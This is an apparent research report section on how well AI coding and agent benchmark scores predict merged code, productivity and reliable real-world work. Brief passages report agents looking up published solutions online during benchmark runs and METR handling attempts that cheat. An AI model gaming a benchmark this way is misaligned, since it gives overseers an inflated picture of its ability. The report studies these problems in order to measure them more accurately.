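METR also converted both measures into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it has an estimated 50% chance of success.

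| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon, by tests | Time horizon, by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The figures in the maintainers' column fluctuate, partly because SWE-bench Verified has few long or very short tasks, so some are extrapolated. METR trusts only the conclusion that tests give much longer time horizons than maintainers do, and considers the estimated trends too noisy to use.

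Entropic Thoughts' widely discussed blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a bolder conclusion from the merge rates, that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It compared three ways of predicting each model's merge rate from those of the other four: a rising line, a single step up followed by a plateau, and a constant. The constant predicted best, with a mean squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

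Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. Those errors mean the constant typically misses by about 10 points and the line by about 11, while each adjusted merge rate has a standard error of about 6 points from sampling alone. The test also puts the line at a disadvantage, because the line has to extrapolate when predicting the first or last model from the others. The re-analysis does show that the data don't establish steady growth in merge rates either. Its author adds that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

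### Would better prompts and feedback close the gap?

Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after review. The study used a single harness, and the agents may have lacked instructions that a project would normally give. METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and it thinks better prompting and more work on the harness would likely solve many of the quality problems.

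The review was also artificial because the issues were old and the maintainers had no continuous integration, the automated system that runs a project's tests and style checks on each proposed change. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they had to spot other problems by eye. In a live project, the automated checks would flag a formatting error within minutes, and an agent could probably fix it without involving a maintainer.

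The reply is convincing for code quality and less so for core failures. An agent can act on a comment that its function duplicates an existing one. But when a patch passes every test and still has a bug, someone has to find the bug before anyone can give feedback. That takes maintainer time, which the agent was supposed to save. METR suggests measuring how long agents and humans each take to reach a finished patch, including rounds of review, but its own study doesn't do this.

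The pass rate is still a poor forecast of unaided work, but a company with a good harness, clear guidelines and people to review the output could get considerably more out of the same model than the merge rates suggest.

### Merge rates in public repositories

Agents already submit pull requests to real projects, where people choose the tasks and can ask for revisions. Much of the research on these pull requests uses AIDev, a dataset covering five coding agents on GitHub: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests, and *AIDev* (2026) describes a version with 932,791. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 pull requests created between December 2024 and July 2025 in more popular repositories.

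*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) kept only closed pull requests that had drawn a review or comment from someone other than their creator. Merge rates for these 7,156 pull requests ranged from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for Codex, far higher than in METR's study. These figures don't refute METR's, because they reflect several kinds of selection.

People decide which tasks to give an agent and, often, what to do with the result. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign an issue to Copilot, which opens the pull request itself, while developers run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code directly. A developer who runs an agent directly can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. If an agent makes 100 attempts, the developer discards 50, and the project merges 40 of the other 50, the merge rate is 80%, although only 40% of the attempts were useful.

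The person who accepts the work may also be the person who asked for it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that when a developer launches Codex, Cursor or Claude Code, the pull request appears under that developer's own account. Only 39.7% of the pull requests in the subset drew a review or comment from another account, and 24.2% received a formal review. Other people may have read the code without commenting, but a merge in this dataset often doesn't show that anyone besides the developer approved the work.

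Acceptance rates also depend heavily on which pull requests are counted. Copilot's rate is 68.0% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* and 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). Counting only closed pull requests that drew a response excludes those still waiting for attention, which probably explains part of the difference. The ranking of agents also varies between studies. Codex comes first in both of these, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates higher odds of a merge for Claude than for Codex, though the difference isn't statistically significant. A merge rate pooled across agents mostly reflects Codex, which accounts for 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests.

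Rejection isn't a reliable sign of bad work either. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that agents' pull requests often fail because a reviewer abandons them, they duplicate another submission, or the project's automated build fails. Only the build failures are much use for judging the code.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's fixes for slow or wasteful code. Projects merged 41% of the agents' fixes and 80% of the human ones. Trust in the contributor may account for some of this difference. Among fixes without a recorded approval, projects merged 61% of the human ones but only 12% of the agents'.

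The same study then measured whether 30 of the agents' merged fixes worked. Eighteen delivered the improvement on the main workload, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fixes also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was not evidence that the fix did anything.

Maintainers, like tests, can pass flawed work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of agents' refactoring changes, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Many of the merged changes introduced new pylint warnings, often while removing old ones. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues for following code after the merge to see how long it survives and how much maintenance it needs. Acceptance rates predict usefulness better than test results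 do, but they are still an indirect measure of it.

### Benchmarks of mergeability

Field data can't separate an agent's quality from its users' choices, and having maintainers review every new model is too expensive. A third approach is to write maintainers' standards into the benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues did this at Cognition, the company behind Devin, in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. Another benchmark, *Needle in the Repo* (2026), specifically tests maintainability.

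For each FrontierCode task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers the ones whose failure would stop a merge. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise it passes and gets a score based on all the criteria, including lesser ones such as readability. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as style. The verifier also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. This would catch the uninformative tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may change.

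The standard for a blocker can be demanding. In one task, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a codebase. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line will move. The maintainer counted this as a blocker, and no test of current behaviour would detect it.

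At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. It scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Each set contains the one before, so if the settings were the same throughout, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50. How mergeable an agent's work looks therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark's developers choose. At the end of June, Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set, with a pass rate of 57.6%.

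FrontierCode is also relevant to the argument about prompting, because it gives agents each project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. The low scores on the hardest tasks suggest that written guidelines alone don't solve the problem, although the agents get no review comments to respond to.

There are reasons for caution about the scores. Lu and colleagues say that a real maintainer would approve any patch that meets the criteria, but they don't give a human baseline or compare the benchmark's verdicts with maintainers' decisions on the same patches. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so maintainers may disagree about which flaws should block a merge. Cognition sells a coding agent itself, and outsiders can't check the benchmark's tasks because Cognition keeps them private to prevent leaks.

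The benchmark has also changed quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online and that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so scores from different versions aren't safe to compare. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter whose writer was involved in the project, describes a sharp acceleration on FrontierCode's easier tasks towards December 2025. This is some evidence against the idea that mergeability has stalled, but the source is an interested party and gives no figures.

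FrontierCode's published scores also don't show how many patches pass the behavioural tests but fail on quality, which is the comparison METR made. No published study appears to have repeated METR's review with models released in 2026, so the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers is unmeasured for current models.

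## Do higher scores show up in finished work and productivity?

Merging a patch is only a step towards releasing a product that people use or finishing a project sooner. Developers who adopt AI coding tools produce more code, often much more, but the gain shrinks at each step between writing code and getting people to use it. Productivity studies rarely record which model a developer used, so their results are hard to compare with benchmark scores for the same agent.

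### Randomised trials with developers

A pass rate measures an agent working alone, while a productivity trial measures a person using a tool, including the time they spend writing instructions, waiting and checking. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled three early company experiments, covering 4,867 developers, in which a random subset got an assistant that suggests code as they type. Developers using it completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

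METR got the opposite result in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). As Quartz (2026) points out, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, so self-reported gains are poor evidence.

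This result is now historical, since it comes from the tools of early 2025. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include no effect.

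METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it, and another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

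A trial can miss a large effect if developers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and not affect the other seven. The true saving is 15%, but if the developer withholds those three, the trial measures no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

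The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also warns that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

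AI did not cause all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. Two alternative methods gave smaller average effects of adoption, about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

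The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so there is little sign that people split their work into smaller pull requests, as a target like this tempts them to do. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. These figures do not measure the value of the added code, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Reviewers handled much of the increase in pull requests. The company's total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

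The company still merged 85% of pull requests, down slightly from 91%, and developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But merge rates are a weaker measure of quality at this company than they were in 2024, because a merge means less when nobody has read the code closely. Many defects also never lead anyone to undo a change.

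Reviewers may be paying less attention to AI-written code elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests in AI developers' open-source repositories, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

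### From written code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work independently on an assigned task brought it to 180%.

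The gains were much smaller in projects and releases than in lines of code. Developers who had adopted all three generations wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that others can install).

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, though barely on one of the four. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them, and MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews didn't either. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, but the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

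The shrinking gains are what one would expect if people remain the bottleneck. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, which is low. To see what this implies, let $C$ be the amount of code and $H$ the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 before anyone adopts AI. If the two inputs have equal weight, output is

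$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $H$ stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26%, which is also the most that any amount of code could add. The equal weights are illustrative, and the actual model chains several such stages together.

An agent could therefore be twice as good at writing code, as its benchmark score might suggest, while the number of finished products rises by only a fifth. But the same small rise could occur if the score overstated the agent's ability, because code that passes its tests but needs a lot of repair would also keep reviewers busy and hold back releases. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to measure how much review and rework each accepted change needed.

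The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and some code written during the study may not have shipped yet. Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from one year earlier, so other changes during that year could affect the estimates. They tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI.

### Tests that resemble paid work

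Benchmark developers have tried to get closer to economic outcomes by using tasks that people have paid for or plausibly would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Scale AI, which helped develop the index, says a typical project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200.

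Human graders compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept. The highest rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). The Decoder attributes the higher figure to Claude Fable 5 and reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

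GDPval also relies on human graders. It covers 44 occupations, and experts say whether they prefer a model's work or a professional's without knowing which is which (*ShellBench*, 2026).

AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests whether agents can find the relevant information, which both of these mostly leave out. Its 91 tasks belong to projects lasting several weeks, and the agent has to work from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. In June 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in the rubric on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Weaker models often missed files or produced unusable output, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found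 only by combining several sources.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects that more than 250 experts contributed from their completed work in 55 fields. It mostly uses scripts instead of human graders. The scripts compare the agent's files with the expert's, and a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions where no script can do the job. The best agent in the paper, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark later recorded 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 on almost the same set. A revised version with 122 tasks has replaced that set, and the leader there, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a pass rate of 45.9%. There is reason to treat these figures with caution because Zhang and colleagues found flaws in many of the benchmark's verifiers, and most of those flaws made the verifiers too lenient.

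All four tests give the agent a defined assignment and judge what it delivers, but much professional work consists of deciding what the assignment should be. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a similar benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean AI could take over whole jobs.

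### One piece of work, three different scores

Suppose an agent writes a market report that meets 18 of a rubric's 20 criteria. If a pass requires every criterion, the report fails. With partial credit, it scores 90%. An expert who compares it with a professional's report may well prefer the agent's, because the professional also missed something or the two unmet criteria don't matter much to the expert.

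All-criteria scoring produces low pass rates on long tasks with many criteria. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, independently of the others, it meets all of them only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of the time. At 95% per criterion, the pass rate is 36%, so a five-point gain in partial credit roughly triples it. Real errors tend to cluster, so actual figures will differ, but this is one reason an agent can look nearly useless under all-criteria scoring and quite capable under partial credit.

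The leaders on the revised Agents' Last Exam, as listed on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page, illustrate the difference:

| Model | Full marks (pass rate) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 69.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra but had a lower average score. Sun and colleagues' results show a clearer reversal. On the 67 easiest tasks, GPT-5.5 got full marks more often in Codex than in their own harness (38.1% against 32.8%), but its average score was lower in Codex (64.7% against 67.4%).

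Whether partial credit or complete success better predicts usefulness depends on what happens to unfinished work. Partial credit is a better measure of the time saved if an accountant will check and complete a spreadsheet anyway, but only complete success counts if the file goes straight into a tax return. Partial credit can also understate how much of the work the agent completed. Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam have a precondition, such as a machine tool's path being free of collisions, and the script gives zero to any attempt that fails it.

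If graders had to pick a winner, two equally good professionals would each win about half of their comparisons. A 50% win rate therefore means parity, whereas a 50% pass rate on an all-criteria scale means that half of the work fails at least one criterion. A preference for one piece of work also doesn't establish that either piece is good enough to use.

### Research papers that the original authors rejected

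Rubrics are hardest to write when nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like, as in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. Claude had six days per question, $3,000 to run the model, and further credits for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

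The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, where 6 is a strong accept. They found the experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed.

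Poor judgement seems to have been a bigger obstacle than a lack of resources. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive experiments, and both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They could ask a second copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. Many of its objections matched those of the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

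Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that conference reviewing is erratic, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. However, scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced similar failures.

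Despite the rejections, the agents did not get stuck in engineering errors they couldn't resolve, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted before the experiment that they would. An agent could therefore earn an accurate high score on a benchmark of such engineering steps, and the research project could still fail.

### Scores and outcomes for the same agent

METR's maintainer study still links benchmark scores to human verdicts most directly, because the maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests. None of the productivity studies above links scores to outcomes as directly. METR's trials compared work with AI to work without it, and didn't assign developers to models with different pass rates. Demirer and colleagues grouped developers by type of tool and found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. That is consistent with better models helping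 more, but launch timing doesn't measure how much a particular model contributed.

He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of new models released during their study period, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They couldn't, because the company's records don't show which model a developer used, and each release coincided with a steep rise in AI use. When they entered a fictitious release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Between October 2025 and April 2026, leading models improved on benchmarks and this company's developers merged more code, but the study doesn't establish that one caused the other.

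An agent's score on a test that resembles paid work can be compared with its scores on other tests, but not with its performance in actual work. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 in Codex passes 82% of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, but gets full marks on only 23.3% of the Linux tasks in Agents' Last Exam. For this agent, a high score on short technical tasks therefore overstates how well it does on long professional ones.

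Models can also rank differently from one test to another. In Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 24.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (22.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (15.8%), both in Claude Code. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 comes last of the three, and Fable 5's automation rate is more than twice as high. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the harnesses may have differed between the tests. The index also includes many visual projects, such as 3D models and animations, so its ranking may not suit a company that mainly wants help with spreadsheets.

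Mondal and Bhardwaj cite an example from outside AI agents. The Epic Sepsis model, a hospital warning system, did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. It is one of 28 cases they collected from education, healthcare, law and software in which measured performance didn't match real usefulness. These cases show that the mismatch occurs in several fields, but not how often a good score is followed by a good outcome.

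### What deploying teams rely on instead

Companies that run agents can observe outcomes directly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the people behind 86 agents that were in use or being piloted. Human judgement was the main evaluation method for 74% of these agents. Three quarters of teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system by giving them to different users.

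One reason is that few benchmarks exist for tasks such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment, and they are hard to build. So the survey isn't evidence that teams tried benchmark scores and found them misleading. It does show that teams could deploy agents without such scores, usually under close supervision. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Most of the agents had human users, who could notice errors, and some teams had experts make the final check on the output.

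Teams that measured productivity usually compared how long a job took with and without the agent. Some reported that agents finished in minutes work that took people ten times as long. These figures are self-reported, and they come from systems that were not abandoned before reaching users.

Switching to a better model didn't always help. Teams had adapted their instructions and software to a particular model's behavior, and replacing it could break a working system, so some kept the old model running alongside the new one. A developer would therefore still have to test a model with a higher pass rate in the company's own harness, preferably with an A/B test.

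Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and caution against treating the percentages as industry-wide estimates. Models and available benchmarks have changed a great deal since then.

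## Does a pass carry over to repeated runs and new tasks?

A company that deploys an agent will give it the same kinds of job repeatedly, in the company's own harness, on tasks that no benchmark contains. A published pass rate usually comes from one or a few runs on a fixed list of tasks, some of which have been on the public internet for years. Even when a pass is correct and people would accept the work, it doesn't show whether the agent would pass the same task again or pass a new one.

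### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose an erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both have a pass rate of 80%. Pass@k (at least one of *k* attempts passes) and pass^k (all *k* pass) tell them apart. If $p_t$ is the agent's chance of passing task $t$, and the benchmark has $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(1-(1-p_t)^k\right), \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t^{\,k}.$$

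With eight attempts per task, the two agents look completely different:

| | Pass rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 80% | over 99.9% | 17% |
| Steady agent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An agent with an average pass rate of $p$ has a pass^k of at least $p^k$ and at most $p$, so a pass rate of 80% is compatible with any pass^8 from 17% to 80%. The range narrows as the pass rate approaches 100%. An agent that fails only 1% of its attempts has a pass^8 between 92% and 99%, so its pass rate is already a close estimate of its reliability over eight runs.

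The erratic agent is more useful if someone checks the output and can easily spot a wrong result, because the user can simply run it again. If nobody checks, both agents get one job in five wrong, but the steady agent is more useful because a team can learn which jobs it fails and give those to people. When the check is imperfect, retrying is riskier than pass@k implies. On a task the steady agent can't do, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong work would accept at least one of eight wrong attempts 57% of the time, if its errors are independent.

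Nobody knows $p_t$ exactly, so evaluators estimate pass^k from repeated runs. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools, estimates it from the number of runs per task, $n$, and the number that succeeded, $c$. The standard estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. For a task with six successes in eight runs, this gives a pass^4 of 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average.

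### How consistent agents are in practice

Developers of customer-service benchmarks often report pass^k because a company needs to give the right refund to every customer with the same complaint. Agents do poorly on successors to τ-bench. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which requires agents to find information in unstructured documents, the best pass^4 was 13.4%, by GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Flash was competitive on a single attempt, but its score fell more steeply when it had to succeed repeatedly. Both models predate the current generation, so newer ones may do better.

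*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports an average pass^1 of 20.7% and a pass^3 of 8.3% for a small model called Tracer-Low. Its pass^3 would be about 0.9% if it had the same chance of success on every task, and 20.7% if it always solved the same tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026) proposes measuring robustness by dividing pass^k by the pass rate, which gives 40% for Tracer-Low. The model therefore repeats its successes far more often than it would if every task were equally hard for it, but it fails to repeat most of them across all three attempts.

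*Divergent Paths* (2026) ran three models 50 times on each of 200 tasks from τ²-bench. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed and failed at least once each on 94 of the tasks, Qwen3-Next on 111 and GPT-5-mini on 123. The researchers had first screened the tasks with one of these models, so the tasks may not be typical. Mixed results are also more likely with 50 runs because even rare failures can show up. An agent with a 98% chance of passing a task on each run would fail at least once in 50 runs about 64% of the time.

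Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at whether newer models are more dependable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended assistant tasks, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had survived a check for errors. Their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

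where $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs on task $t$ that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. (Five runs flatter an inconsistent agent a little, and the erratic agent would on average get 0.49.) An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure means little without the pass rate next to it.

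Over those two years accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Models also got better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they didn't get noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Users need that information to know when to step in.

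The overall score depends on some debatable choices. It weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and an agent loses consistency points if it reaches the same correct result by a different route or uses more computing time on one run than on another. An auditor may care about the route, but many users won't. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such choices are subjective. They also used only one harness per benchmark. But the finding that agents often fail tasks they have already solved doesn't depend on the weights.

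Such data are scarce mainly because they are expensive to collect. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an agent has to build a whole customer-service agent. The benchmark's developers could afford only one attempt per task for each configuration, and they say the variation between repeated builds is unknown.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

People sometimes read METR's time horizons as a measure of reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which METR also used in its maintainer study. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon,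 the task length at which the same curve predicts success 80% of the time.

The steepness of the curve determines how far apart the two horizons are. A logistic curve of this kind has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. Setting $P(t)$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it is a sixteenth. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours could therefore have an 80% horizon of an hour or of fifteen minutes.

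The 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. In METR's estimates from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes against 2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes against 32). The margins of error were wide and both models are now old, but someone who needed dependable results on half-hour tasks would have learned little from the 50% horizon.

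An 80% horizon doesn't mean that the agent will succeed on a given task four times in five. It averages over tasks of the same length, so an agent with erratic results on each task would have the same horizon as one with consistent results if their average success rates matched. The figures also depend on how METR scores attempts that cheat. They come from software and research tasks, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) starts from the observation that AI abilities differ greatly between types of task.

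Some evidence suggests that horizons carry over to a different selection of software tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated them for 14 models with a revised task suite and new evaluation software, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals are wide, and the new suite tests much the same kind of work.

### Old tasks and fresh ones

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. An agent with internet access can also look up the published solution, which it can't do for a new bug. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that in early runs on SWE-bench Verified with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published repair from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off network access.

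The obvious test for contamination is to compare a model's scores on old tasks with its scores on tasks written after its training ended. A drop doesn't prove contamination, because the fresh tasks may just be harder. An older model, trained before either set existed, can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a new model passes 80% of the old tasks and 65% of the fresh ones, while the older model passes 50% and 45%. If the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is rarely exactly true, it explains about five points of the new model's drop, and contamination could explain the other ten.

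Benchmark developers can also keep most of their tasks secret. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of the 1,490 tasks in Agents' Last Exam and plan to swap tasks between the public and private sets over time. As with FrontierCode, outsiders can't check the hidden tasks for faulty verifiers.

Even without a leak, an agent can score lower on new tasks because it or its developers have adapted to the old ones. Patel and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which 149 teams built agents for maintaining industrial equipment. On the planning track, teams scored on average 11.3 points lower on the hidden evaluation than on the public leaderboard.

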